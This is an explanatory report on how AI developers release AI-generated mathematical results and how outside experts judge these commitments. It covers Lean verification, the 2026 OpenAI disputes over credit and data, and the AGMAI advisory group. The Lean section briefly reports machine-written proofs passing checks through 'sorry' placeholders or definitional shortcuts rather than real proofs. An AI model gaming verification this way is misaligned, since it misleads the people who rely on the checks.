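# Voluntary commitments by AI developers on releasing scientific results, and how outside experts judge whether they were kept

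## How scientific results are normally released, and what a developer can promise

A release commitment is a public statement by an AI developer, not legally binding, about how it will make its research results available. Such commitments became a topic of active discussion in 2026, when AI companies began announcing mathematical and scientific results, sometimes in large numbers, from internal models. Outsiders cannot rerun the work of these models because the developer uses them but has not released them. Scientists asked for rules, and in September the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), nine unpaid mathematicians and physicists hosted at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, made one set of recommendations. OpenAI said it drew on their advice, and other experts then looked at what it had released.

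Most of the cases come from mathematics, which makes a company's word easier to check. A mathematical paper contains, at least in principle, everything a trained reader needs to verify it, while readers of a laboratory paper have to trust that the apparatus worked as described.

### The usual route

A mathematician with a new theorem posts the manuscript as a preprint, a public version that no journal has reviewed yet, usually on the server arXiv. arXiv's volunteer moderators check that a submission looks like scholarly work in the right category, but they do not referee it. The author also sends the paper to a journal and, if the result matters, gives talks where colleagues ask questions. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) restates the norm behind these practices, which is that authors should understand the argument, have verified it themselves and take full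 responsibility for it.

The norm matters more than outsiders might expect, because journal review is less thorough than its reputation suggests. *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review* (Greiffenhagen, 2023) draws on 95 interviews, nearly all with journal editors. Most papers get one referee, because reading a proof properly takes so much work that editors consider a second reading wasteful. A typical report takes eight to ten hours, though one interviewee recalled spending six weeks on nothing else. Referees rarely check every line. They look for the few places where a proof of that kind could fail, and they are less strict with authors who have a good track record. On average, papers appear in a journal more than a year after the preprint. All the interviewees put the main responsibility for correctness on the author; one editor assigned 100% to the author and a further 85% to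 the referee. One referee said review "adds a bit of certainty", and the rest comes later, if other mathematicians use the result and it holds up.

This arrangement therefore depends on a first check that happens before anyone else sees the paper. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) report that they set groups of commercially available AI agents to work on theoretical research and within weeks had more output than they could review in months. They argue that when people produce more than they can read, the first check has already been lost, and no number of later checks can replace it.

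Preprint servers are affected too. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reported that arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, about twice as many as two years before, and announced a tighter limit of two new papers a month per author from 1 October. In May, arXiv had already set a one-year ban for submissions with incontrovertible evidence that the authors never checked what a language model wrote for them (FlowingData, 2026). It also does not accept an AI tool as an author. All these rules assume that a person will put their name to each paper. In September, OpenAI said that one internal model had resolved more than 100 open problems. At two papers a month, a single mathematician would need over four years to post all of those results separately on arXiv under their own name.

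### What an internal model changes

In August 2026, by Gusev and Bernal Neira's account, an Anthropic employee with no mathematical training asked an unreleased version of the company's Claude model to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis, which says that certain special points of a function all lie on one line. The model did not prove the hypothesis, but it did prove that more than 66% of the points lie on the line, up from the previous record of about 42%. The employee could not have vouched for any of the proof. Human mathematicians then read and condensed the argument, and reviewers examined specific gaps. People therefore understood the theorem only after it had been proved, which is the reverse of the usual order.

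In that case, people eventually understood the proof. Nothing guarantees that this will happen with other proofs, and until it does, nobody can give a seminar on the result, answer hostile questions about it or take responsibility for its mistakes. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorsed, lists among the field's values that specific authors take credit and responsibility for a result, and that understanding an argument should in principle require no proprietary knowledge or equipment.

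Once the company publishes a complete proof, a competent reader can check it without access to the model that produced it, so the harm done by keeping the model closed is easy to overstate. But outsiders cannot check which prompts the staff used, how much a human steered the model, what the computation cost, or whether the work drew on somebody's unpublished idea. They have only the word of a company that is also advertising a product. The Leiden signatories complained that results were announced by press release or blog post, on the market's timetable, and often without a paper.

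A developer's choice of which results to publish deserves particular suspicion. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a partly automated run over 700 of the mathematician Paul Erdős's problems. The system flagged 212 candidate solutions. Of the 200 that were graded, 63 were correct and 13 were meaningful. Readers can see how often the system failed because the researchers reported the whole count. A company that ran the same experiment privately and published only the 13 would have made its model look much stronger without saying anything false. This is why AGMAI recommended in September that laboratories disclose how many comparable problems their models tried and failed to solve.

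### Formalization and Lean

There is one part of the job that outsiders can hand to a machine. Formalization means writing a theorem and its proof in a language precise enough for a computer to check every step. The language in most of these cases is Lean, which began at Microsoft Research and has a large shared library of checked mathematics called Mathlib. Here is how Mathlib states Euclid's theorem that the prime numbers never run out:

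`theorem exists_infinite_primes (n : ℕ) : ∃ p, n ≤ p ∧ Prime p`

The first part is a name. The rest means that for every natural number n there exists a p such that n is at most p and p is prime. The word "infinite" appears only in the name, but the statement implies that there are infinitely many primes, because however large n is, there is a prime at or above it.

The proof that follows in the library is a modern version of Euclid's. The product of all the numbers from 1 to n, plus 1, has a smallest prime factor, p. If p were smaller than n, it would be one of the numbers in the product, so it would divide both the product and the product plus 1. It would then have to divide 1, which no prime does.

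Lean treats the statement as a specification and the proof as a program that has to meet it. *Construction-Verification* (2026) explains that verifying the proof is then a type check, which programming languages already perform. A program called the kernel does the checking, and it is deliberately small so that people can audit it. It applies the same rules whether a person or an AI wrote the proof, and it is just as reliable on long proofs as on short ones. *A Lean Formalization of Hamilton's Three-Manifold Theorem* (2026) runs to 1,945,081 lines, which is too long for anyone to read through.

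Typing "sorry" in a Lean proof makes the system accept a step for now without proof. The teaching notes for Brown CS1715, a university course, do this in their version of Euclid's theorem, at the point where the chosen factor has to be prime. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite an audit that rejected 19 of 44 machine-written proofs for using this placeholder. These gaps are easy to find because Lean can list every assumption a proof rests on. If a proof passes Lean's check and the list contains no unexpected assumptions, then for practical purposes the formal statement follows from its definitions.

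A proof that Lean accepts may still not prove the statement people care about. If "n ≤ p ∧" were deleted from the line above, the theorem would claim only that a prime exists, which the number 2 proves. Lean would accept that proof, and the theorem could still be called "exists_infinite_primes", because the kernel does not check whether a name fits its statement. The same problem would arise if the line stayed the same but "Prime" were redefined to mean only "greater than 1". Then p = n + 2 would satisfy the statement, and the list of assumptions would show nothing wrong.

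Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI*, give a version of this that a translator could produce by accident. Fermat's last theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in natural numbers when n is greater than 2. The unstated assumption is that natural numbers start at 1. In Lean they start at 0, which makes 0ⁿ + 1ⁿ = 1ⁿ a solution, so an AI could return a certified disproof of the mistranslated theorem.

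Research-level work has the same problem. In one 2026 project that Gusev and Bernal Neira describe, 34 of 71 Lean tasks passed through a shortcut in a definition, without a real proof. In another, on the theory of gases, a human reader noticed that a theorem held only because the class of functions it applied to contained nothing but the zero function. A formal statement too weak for its claim also came up in the review of OpenAI's proof about quantum Yang–Mills theory, in the autumn of 2026.

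Comparing a statement with its intended meaning is far less work than refereeing a proof, because the statement and its definitions are usually much shorter. It still takes someone who knows the field, as does judging whether the result is new, whom it should credit, and whether anyone learns anything from it, none of which a kernel checks. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) found that in 96 projects from OpenAI's library of AI-written mathematics, 40% of the formal proofs were larger with their intermediate claims than without them, compared with 13% in Mathlib. Many of the intermediate claims therefore did little to simplify the proofs. A certified proof can be a poor explanation, which is presumably one reason why Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), written by 32 mathematicians, favours using formal proof to supplement existing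 practice, with subject experts guiding it.

### How far a company can go in taking advice

When outsiders tell a company how to release its results, it might respond in four ways. Public descriptions tend to blur the differences between them.

- It can consult. The company asks and listens, and owes nothing afterwards. AGMAI describes its own position in these terms: it gives advice, has no decision-making power at any company, and leaves responsibility for each decision with the company that makes it.
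- It can say that it "drew on" the advice. This is a public claim, but a nearly unfalsifiable one, since it would be true of a company that followed one recommendation in ten. It becomes testable only if the company goes on to list which recommendations it followed. That list is self-reported adherence.
- It can adopt the advice in full. Then any missing item is a breach that anyone can point to. Some slack remains in the wording: AGMAI asks for formalization "as far as possible" and for deposit in a repository "in a timely manner", and somebody has to decide what those phrases require.
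- It can bind itself by contract. The other party could then go to court, and might obtain the right to inspect records. A release commitment, by definition, stops short of this.

Even if a company adopted every recommendation, outsiders could not fully check its compliance. Anyone can check whether a Lean file exists and compiles, but if the company publishes the cost of the computation or the number of failed attempts, outsiders can't tell whether the figure is right. They would need a right to inspect the company's records, which companies do not usually volunteer. In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Hairer (2026) mentions only one obligation in the AGMAI arrangement, the advisers' duty of confidentiality.

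### Three jobs for outside experts

An outside expert may advise a company before a release, review a result, or judge whether the company kept its promise. An adviser needs to know the field and the company's plans. A reviewer needs the proof and a lot of time. An expert judging a promise needs its exact wording, fixed before the release, and evidence of what the company did, some of which only the company holds.

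People often confuse these jobs. Hairer, a mathematician and one of AGMAI's nine members, wrote about a "torrent of misinformation" the day after the group became public, and felt he had to spell out that its members took no money and were independent of OpenAI. Some of the confusion comes from small differences in wording. According to Gusev and Bernal Neira, OpenAI said the group would help coordinate the release of its results. AGMAI described its task as advising OpenAI on how to coordinate the release. Under OpenAI's wording, the nine mathematicians share responsibility for whatever is released, whereas under AGMAI's they only give advice that OpenAI may ignore.

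When a panel finds a proof correct, it has not also established that the company credited earlier work properly or disclosed its prompts, unless someone asked it to check. A company could also follow every recommendation on the list and still publish a proof with a gap. The person who gave the advice is not an obvious choice to judge how well the company followed it, because a successful release also reflects well on the adviser. Under a voluntary commitment, no one is responsible for judging compliance unless the company creates that role. Otherwise, the work falls to whoever has the expertise and spare time, using whatever the company has chosen to publish.

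## The disputes of summer 2026, before there was an advisory group

### The Leiden Declaration

Mathematicians wrote down what they expected of AI research before most of the disputes began. In September 2025, about 60 people from ten countries, including philosophers and historians, met at the Lorentz Center in Leiden to discuss the mechanization of mathematical research. A working group of 16 spent the next eight months drafting the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which it published on 2 June 2026. More than 2,600 people have signed it.

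Two weeks before the Declaration was published, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved an Erdős conjecture about unit distances. The Declaration was not a reply to that announcement, though the timing made it look like one. According to *"there's this like massive exogenous force" haunting mathematics*, in the newsletter Silicon Reckoner, the publication date had been under discussion for more than a month, and nobody who wrote the Declaration knew OpenAI's announcement was coming.

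Most of the recommendations are for mathematicians. The working group wants every paper to include a section disclosing the tools and computing resources used to produce it. Human authors should take responsibility for the correctness of the arguments and the completeness and accuracy of the citations, and they should not credit automated systems. AI tools are known to be poor at attribution, so authors who use them should search for the sources of the ideas and say in the paper if they cannot find them. Professional societies should keep insisting on peer-reviewed publication, and might require outside review before a paper is submitted.

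The group asked much less of companies. It observed that mathematicians have a recognized voice in universities and public policy but none in corporate decisions. It called on collaborations between mathematicians and industry to meet at least the standards that mathematicians expect of their colleagues, and to let employees speak openly about company policy. A company that proves theorems with its own staff and model may not count as such a collaboration. The group also did not assign anyone to record who complied. It hoped that professional organizations would endorse the text and add their own provisions.

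In *The Leiden Declaration*, Bachman, a mathematics professor, objects that these recommendations do more to preserve the culture of mathematics than its values. He agrees that attribution matters and that AI developers have to fix their models' missing citations. But mathematicians customarily cite only the papers a proof relies on directly, not the earlier papers behind those. If AI comes to produce most new theorems, human work will lie further back in the chain, and even scrupulously cited papers will stop mentioning it. Bachman also objects to the suggestion that preserving the group's values "may be worth a delay in obtaining results", which in his view puts the customs of the profession ahead of knowledge. And he finds no guidance on what to do with a formally verified proof that runs to 10 billion lines, which nobody could read in a lifetime. He would rather see mathematicians invent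 new forms of recognition and new standards for publication.

Bachman is probably right about the long run. But the complaints that summer were mostly about immediate sources, which the existing custom already covers.

Other critics thought the Declaration did not go far enough. One was the mathematician Tasmin, who called its statements intelligent and unobjectionable in *Mathematicians need to act*, an essay from early August. Tasmin wanted mathematicians to stop collaborating with AI companies for the foreseeable future. The companies needed mathematicians' technical knowledge, checking and write-ups, so withholding these would give mathematicians leverage. A release that OpenAI had just made prompted the essay.

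### Ten results in August

On Saturday 1 August, OpenAI announced in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that an internal version of Astra, its next major model, had solved or made progress on ten open problems. The release included a 249-page manuscript and a set of Lean certificates under an open licence. Quartz reported that none of the certificates contained "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. OpenAI also published the model's narration of its reasoning for each problem. The company said the tokens needed to find all the solutions would have cost roughly $2,000 at the prices it charged for an existing model.

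The release was fairly open by the standards of the industry, but OpenAI disclosed little about how it had obtained the proofs. In Science Media Centre Spain's *OpenAI announces the results of ten mathematical research problems*, Senén Barro Ameneiro, a computer scientist at the University of Santiago de Compostela, compared the results to winning 20,000 euros with a 20-euro lottery ticket, which sounds less impressive if the winner had bought 5,000 euros' worth of tickets. OpenAI had disclosed the cost of the successful attempts, but not how many other problems the model had failed on or how many attempts the solved ones took. Barro was also not aware of any prompts that OpenAI had published.

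Some specialists heard about the results in advance. Yuen (2026), in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, describes how this worked for one of the ten results. It concerns games in which two players, who may share entangled particles but cannot talk to each other, answer a referee's questions. If the players cannot be sure of winning a single game, their chance of winning every copy shrinks as they play more copies at once. In 2016 Yuen proved that it shrinks at least polynomially in the number of copies. The new proof starts from that paper and shows that it shrinks exponentially.

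A couple of days before the release, Lijie Chen sent the write-up to Yuen and a couple of other people. Yuen was busy and had not looked at it when OpenAI made the announcement. He was disappointed when he read it. The text covered routine setup at length, then introduced the decisive step in its fourth section as though it were obvious. When Yuen sees humans write a paper like that, he wonders what they are trying to hide. He presumed that the proof was correct because there was a Lean version, but the Lean version did not help him understand it. He thought a couple more prompts would have cleaned up the writing.

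Yuen's post covers only one of the ten results, and other specialists may have had more time. In his case, though, sending the draft achieved almost nothing. He had spent years on the problem, but OpenAI released the proof without his comments. An outsider told only that OpenAI had shared the proof with experts beforehand would have had a very different impression of what happened.

In the announcement, OpenAI also expressed "deep respect and understanding" for people worried about AI's effect on mathematics, including the signatories of the Leiden Declaration. It set out the principle that attribution should honestly reflect how a result came about, and said that claiming human authorship for a proof generated entirely by an AI system would be a misrepresentation. Its staff had helped prepare the manuscripts and the Lean proofs, and the company took responsibility for their correctness.

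Compared with the Declaration, this was a partial commitment. The working group had reserved credit for humans, but OpenAI openly credited the arguments to its system and gave a reason. The working group had also made authors responsible for both correctness and citations. OpenAI's announcement accepted responsibility for correctness but did not mention citations, and the release drew objections over its citations.

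OpenAI had said that the ten problems had "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade". One of them was whether every group, in the algebraic sense, is sofic, which roughly means that simpler groups can approximate it faithfully. Astra's proof gave a group that is not sofic. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, was stunned until he read the proof as he would have read a human's. He and some colleagues found that its key step combined ideas from two papers, published in 2016 and 2019. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reported his view that these papers showed human work on the problem had not stalled. OpenAI changed its wording, though it could have argued that a useful idea is not yet progress "on the main result". By 8 August, Il Foglio's *What can we learn from Astra’s results on the ten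 maths problems?* (2026) had described the episode as a triumph followed by clarifications.

The complaint about sphere packing was more serious. The problem is how densely equal balls can fill a space of, for example, 1,000 dimensions, and Astra's proof improved the best estimate. According to Scientific American, the proof depends on an argument that OpenAI presented as its own in the manuscript, but that had first appeared in a 2016 paper by Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University and a collaborator. Miller said OpenAI was deliberately "running roughshod over the work of others". He thought the pattern looked systematic and pointed to research misconduct.

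An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company took responsibility for the correctness of the results and was "meeting the same standards generally expected of human mathematicians". The company planned small updates to the paper that week, which it called standard academic practice.

Miller's complaint combines a claim of missing credit with a claim of misconduct, and the two need different evidence. Anyone who can follow both papers can check whether the argument is in the earlier one and whether the manuscript credits it. If the credit was missing, the manuscript fell short of the Declaration's standard, whatever the reason. Whether there was misconduct depends on what people at OpenAI knew and how hard they looked, because a language model can reproduce a published argument without anyone there recognizing it. Fournier-Facio, who was also critical, thought OpenAI's mathematicians had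 done their best with attribution in the paper, and blamed "the big PR machine that wants to sound as impressive as possible". OpenAI held the drafts, prompts and internal messages that could decide between his view and Miller's.

A university would have procedures for investigating a professor accused of the same thing. Miller took his complaint to a magazine, and OpenAI decided for itself what to correct. The company did meet with mathematicians shortly after the release, at a summit that had been planned for months, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), but the summit gave nobody the authority to examine the complaint.

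### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars, is to determine whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down, with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. On 8 September, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that an internal model "significantly more capable than GPT‑6 Astra" had proved that such a flow can break down. The proof applies a smooth external force to the fluid, which two of the four variants in the official problem statement, C and D, allow. The proof is 166 pages long and came with a Lean formalization.

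OpenAI gave a fuller account of the work than it had in August. It had set groups of AI agents to work on all the open Millennium problems and a few others. The successful group ran about 10,000 agents at once and found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. The agents used about 130 billion output tokens on Navier–Stokes and about 300 billion on everything they tried. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI says it cracked one of math’s grand challenges*, calculated a cost of about $2 million from what OpenAI told reporters, but also cited an estimate of $22.5 million based on the price of Astra.

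The night before the announcement, two mathematicians published a closely related result. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, showed that the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity, break down under a smooth force. They had used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's coding tool Codex, and had been putting their drafts into Codex. Buckmaster also released a statement about his dealings with OpenAI over the previous few days.

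Both sides agree on part of what Buckmaster alleged. He said OpenAI had started on the problem only after hearing about his work with Alpöge. OpenAI wrote that it started on 1 September, after hearing rumours that two Millennium problems had been solved, and later realized the rumours were related to the pair. The accounts differ on when the two sides were first in touch, which dated emails would settle. OpenAI wrote that it contacted the two men after finishing the whole project on 6 September, to offer a joint release and recognize their priority. Buckmaster said they were in touch from 3 September, two days before the agents found the proof.

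The most damaging suspicion was about data. Buckmaster asked whether the model had been trained on the Codex sessions or had access to them. He was told that the model did not look up user data. He said that when he asked again about training, he got no answer. Sébastien Bubeck, who led the project at OpenAI, told reporters that nobody had used the pair's prompts or proofs to prompt the models or direct the agents, and that neither the researchers nor the agents had seen the work before it was public. OpenAI repeated this denial in its post, but added that it could not rule out, though it thought it unlikely, that de-identified data from the two men's use of its products had helped improve its models.

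The denial and the qualification are compatible because they concern different ways a user's text could have been used. OpenAI ruled out that staff had opened a user's files or that an agent had retrieved them while working on the problem. It did not rule out that the text had gone into training months earlier with the names removed. *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the company's rules allow training on personal ChatGPT and Codex accounts unless the user opts out, but exclude business accounts by default. It found no evidence that the pair's drafts had trained the model, and Buckmaster said he did not know. Removing names protects users' privacy but also makes it harder for the company to trace what became of a particular draft.

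The similarity of the two approaches is weaker evidence than it looks. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports Bubeck as saying that OpenAI's model solved its Euler problem by totally different means. OpenAI's Euler result is also a different theorem, with no external force. Its Navier–Stokes proof did follow a method similar to the one Buckmaster and Alpöge had been using, but neither team invented that method. Quanta Magazine reported that both relied heavily on a strategy developed by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called those two the heroes of the story. The agents could read a stored copy of the internet, and OpenAI had told some groups to try the variants with a force, so they could have reached the strategy through published papers. Still, the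 strategy departed radically from what most mathematicians were doing, so it is understandable that Buckmaster was alarmed when he heard OpenAI had used it.

Buckmaster's remaining charges concern the calls of 6 September. He said OpenAI had proposed either that the two sides publish on successive days or that he write up the Navier–Stokes result himself, acknowledging OpenAI's model and leaving out Alpöge, whose employer was the problem. According to Buckmaster, when he refused and said he would go public, Bubeck asked him, "Why would you ruin your career?" Bubeck called the allegations circulating about him "false and inflammatory" and said he had followed academic norms. The technology news site TNW noted that these were one participant's claims about private conversations, that OpenAI disputed Buckmaster's description and that no independent account had emerged.

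The theorem is secure, Buckmaster and Alpöge have priority on the forced Euler problem, which OpenAI acknowledges, and the rumour prompted OpenAI's effort. Nobody outside the company can tell whether the drafts made any difference to the model. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) identified a wider problem of trust, since researchers need to know whether they can safely use a laboratory's tools on unpublished work. Tasmin had described the same fear a month earlier, using the example of an unfinished proof. A person who heard the idea would need three to six months to write it up and would think it in poor taste to do so, whereas a frontier model might do it for about $200. If this fear makes mathematicians keep their ideas to themselves, the damage will be the same whether or not OpenAI's denial is true.

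One institution, the Clay Mathematics Institute, has a formal procedure for judging a solution. It will consider a proposed solution for its prize only after the solution has appeared in a qualifying publication, at least two years have passed, and mathematicians have generally accepted it. That procedure is slow and is not designed to audit a company's training data, and OpenAI said it did not intend to claim the prize. Two days after the announcement, the European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) called the solution a milestone and raised questions about authorship, credit and access to research tools, though a learned society has no power to make a company answer them.

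### The Fields Medallists' statement

On 11 September, three days after the announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published a statement they had worked out among themselves in about a week. Tao (2026) reproduces the text in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* and regrets that there was no time for the kind of consultation that went into the Leiden Declaration. The signatories include Pierre Deligne, Peter Scholze, Maryna Viazovska and Martin Hairer, who later joined AGMAI. By 18 September more than 7,000 people had added their names, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026).

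Terence Tao's signature was notable because he had long been optimistic about AI in mathematics. He had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI only a few months before, according to Howlett in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion*.

The medallists argue that solving a famous problem mattered as a sign that somebody had understood something new. Other mathematicians would then spend years giving talks on the idea and simplifying it until it could go into a textbook. In their view, a company that treats the problems as a benchmark gets solutions without that understanding. They also complain that companies often rush to announce solutions without taking the time to write them up properly or cite earlier work, which raises "severe attribution and plagiarism questions".

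Tao had made a related point on social media a few days earlier. He wrote that AI companies rarely reveal what their models tried without success, even though dead ends often give mathematicians insight they need for other problems. Disclosing failures would therefore help research and give a fairer picture of the model.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, wrote that the medallists' objections would not age well. He argued that what counts as understanding has changed before, with symbolic calculation, computer-assisted proofs, and the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof is too long for any one person to absorb fully. Interpreting an AI's proof may take many mathematicians, but so do some human proofs. This is a fair reply to the worry about understanding, but it does not address the complaint about citations, because even a large group can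 trace an idea to its source only if somebody has the time and incentive to look.

The statement is forceful but contains almost no demands. It ends with a call for mathematicians, AI companies and society to address these issues urgently, but doesn't specify what a company should publish, how long it should wait or whom it should consult. As a result, nobody could show that a company had complied with it or broken it. Perhaps the 25 people who wrote it in a week could not have agreed on more.

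Сизов (2026), in *Ворожнеча OpenAI з математиками загострюється*, reported that OpenAI had withdrawn its sponsorship of a mathematics event at Caltech the day before the statement appeared, after criticism from researchers there. Howlett's article on the statement quotes no response from the company. At the end of October, Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman to Infuriated Mathematicians*, reported that OpenAI's chief executive had acknowledged the disruption to mathematics but said the work must continue.

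By then OpenAI had publicly promised to attribute results honestly, answer for their correctness and meet the standards expected of human mathematicians. Judging whether it had done so fell to people like Miller and Fournier-Facio, who happened to know the relevant papers, and to the reporters who called them. They could compare texts, but they had no agreed list of what a release should contain until AGMAI supplied one on 29 September, and they had no right to ask for anything that was missing.

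## The advisory group and its September 2026 recommendations

### How the group came about

OpenAI responded to the Fields Medallists' statement by approaching several mathematicians about an external advisory board. The mathematicians instead set up an independent group, AGMAI, and announced it on Monday 21 September 2026. According to AGMAI's *Announcing the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the founders made this choice "in agreement with OpenAI". In an interview the same day, one member, Melanie Matchett Wood, put more emphasis on the group's independence from the company. The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Math Professor Joins Independent Group Advising AI Companies on Research Standards* (2026) reported that the mathematicians declined OpenAI's board and organized on their own. "We didn't want to have any special relationship with OpenAI," Wood said, because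 the group wanted to be able to advise any company.

Both accounts can be true if OpenAI took the refusal well. But news readers could easily have thought the group belonged to OpenAI. Сизов reported it under a headline about OpenAI creating an advisory group, though the article called the group independent.

The nine members are François Charles (École normale supérieure, Paris), Camillo De Lellis and Edward Witten (Institute for Advanced Study), Timothy Gowers (Collège de France and Cambridge), Martin Hairer (EPFL in Lausanne and Imperial College London), Nikhil Srivastava (Berkeley), Ulrike Tillmann (Oxford), Ravi Vakil (Stanford) and Wood (Harvard). Gowers, Hairer and Witten have Fields Medals, though Witten is a physicist.

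Nobody pays the members, and the Institute for Advanced Study helps them with IT, legal questions and communications. Hairer says that OpenAI had not contacted all nine beforehand and that nobody else takes part in their conversations. They have signed nothing that limits what they say in public or whom they consult, apart from what he calls "the obvious confidentiality requirements". He does not list these, but they presumably cover unreleased results that companies show the members.

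The group's stated purpose is to advise AI companies on their dealings with mathematical research and to be "one possible channel of communication" between mathematicians and the industry. It offers advice to any company whose models are likely to affect mathematics significantly. Its first task came from OpenAI, which had a large stock of unpublished proofs. OpenAI wrote in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, published the same day as the group's own announcement, that it had begun training a new internal model on 28 August. It reported that less than four weeks later the model had resolved more than 100 long-standing problems across most areas of mathematics, at a pace that surprised the company's own mathematicians.

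OpenAI planned to ask the group how significant new results were, how to prepare and present them, and what academic standards required, according to the Russian technology site iXBT.com. It also wanted advice on how AI tools could serve research and teaching. OpenAI accepted that the members could offer advice it had not asked for, criticize it publicly and choose their own colleagues. The group would not be responsible for advising OpenAI on the pace of its internal progress in mathematics, Сизов reported.

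AGMAI undertakes to advise, to pass messages between mathematicians and companies, and to publish its recommendations, but not to monitor whether companies follow them. Hairer calls the role "purely advisory". The members are free to say in public that a company has ignored their advice, and their opinion would be influential, but they have no right to see the records they would need to prove it. They may also have told OpenAI more than they have published, since the confidentiality rules may cover conversations about particular results.

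### Whether advising was worthwhile

Hairer wrote that nine people could not represent a community with such varied and strongly held views, that laboratories could ignore the group's advice or spin it for publicity, and that anything the group recommended would upset many mathematicians.

He joined anyway, partly because he thought recent releases had shown "abject levels of scholarship". He did not see how mathematicians could go on complaining if they refused to answer when a company asked, sincerely or not, how to do better. He also thought a refusal would give OpenAI an easy publicity win by letting it portray mathematicians as out-of-touch luddites. He had signed a statement that called on mathematicians and companies to address these problems urgently, and he would have felt like a hypocrite turning down the first chance to talk.

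Jerome Buzzi, the first person to comment on Hairer's post, doubted that companies needed advice. If they had been "interested in the slightest" in academic standards, he wrote, they could easily have hired academic mathematicians to help them conform. He thought his colleagues should focus on organizing themselves and understanding the new tools.

Buzzi's doubt is hard to dismiss, because OpenAI already employed mathematicians, and its staff had helped prepare the manuscripts that drew complaints in August. A company can know that it should cite the paper an argument came from without advice from nine eminent advisers. The recommendations might well have made no difference if OpenAI had been their only reader. But AGMAI published them, so anyone could compare a later release with them.

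It is unclear whether a public list puts any pressure on a company. Peter Woit, who teaches at Columbia University, started a discussion of this on his blog the day after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement, before AGMAI existed. Under Woit's *A Modest Proposal* (2026), a commenter who signed as "S" argued that mathematicians had no leverage, because even if every academic boycotted AI, the companies would lose only a modest share of their income. An anonymous commenter disagreed, arguing that the companies sell general tools to people who build and invent things, and that nobody sensible would buy from a supplier that might use their work to compete with them. AGMAI's influence depends on which commenter is closer to the truth, because a company that ignores its advice risks only its reputation.

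### The request to stop

AGMAI published *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* on 29 September, eight days after announcing itself. The members begin by noting that some laboratories are testing advanced mathematical problems on proprietary models that the wider scientific community cannot use. AGMAI does not endorse this practice and asks the laboratories to stop. Most of its advice is still about such testing. It wrote the recommendations "with this practical context in mind", meaning that it expected the testing to continue.

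The group's first published request was that OpenAI stop its internal mathematics work altogether, even though OpenAI had said the previous week that the group would not advise it on the pace of that work. This makes the request bolder than its position in the document suggests.

The final wording almost certainly refers to unreleased models, which is how Woit read it, because the members had just mentioned models that remain inaccessible. Taken literally, it would also cover proprietary models that anyone can pay to use. Under the narrower reading, a company could comply by leaving advanced problems alone or by releasing the model before trying them. The word "advanced" is also open to interpretation. Unsolved problems are the obvious target, and AGMAI probably did not want developers to stop testing new models before release on mathematical questions with known answers, which they do routinely.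 But a company could draw the line between the two to suit itself, and nobody outside would know which problems it had tried until it announced a solution.

The members introduce the numbered norms, but not this request, as "our recommendations themselves". A company could therefore follow every recommendation, truthfully say so, and still have refused the first thing the group asked for. In a statement after OpenAI's October release, the Association for Human Mathematics called the request the "central premise" of the group's position, and also complained that OpenAI claimed to derive its legitimacy from the group (AHM 2026). "Central premise" slightly overstates the request's role, because the members did not make the rest of their advice conditional on it. But the request is more than a preamble, and a fair account of a company's adherence would say whether the company accepted it.

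### The survey

When the group announced itself, it put a feedback form on its website and asked mathematicians what responsible release would mean. It received more than 600 replies. AGMAI says that these informed the recommendations and that "a clear plurality of respondents" supported them.

An option with a plurality has more support than any other, but that can be well under half of respondents. The members gave no percentages when they described the result, and they had promised not to publish replies without the respondents' approval, so outsiders cannot count them. The respondents were also self-selected, and people who fill in a form like this within a few days tend to have strong opinions, though not necessarily the same ones. For comparison, nearly 8,000 people had signed the statement that Tao published on 11 September.

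The survey asked about one situation, in which OpenAI had announced many results without giving details. AGMAI then addressed its recommendations to any laboratory whose models were likely to have a significant impact on mathematics. That extension is reasonable, since many undisclosed proofs would cause the same trouble at Google or Anthropic. But the replies are not direct evidence of what mathematicians want in other cases, such as when a company publishes a single proof in full on the day it announces it. It is also very unlikely that hundreds of people independently asked for the particular metadata file that AGMAI recommends. The plurality more likely supported the general approach, and AGMAI's members worked out the details.

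On 21 September Wood thought it was too early to say what the new norms should be, and the next day Hairer wrote that the members had not completely made up their minds. The group published its recommendations a week later. That was quick for a new code of conduct, but OpenAI had more than 100 results waiting and might not have held them until a slower consultation ended.

### Three principles

AGMAI derives its recommendations from three principles.

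1. A laboratory that produces significant mathematical results should release them responsibly and as soon as possible.
2. A laboratory that releases substantial results without human understanding must take responsibility for ensuring that understanding follows, and should provide significant support for this, including money.
3. The development of that understanding must remain "organic and community led". Laboratories should not direct it, even when they produced the results.

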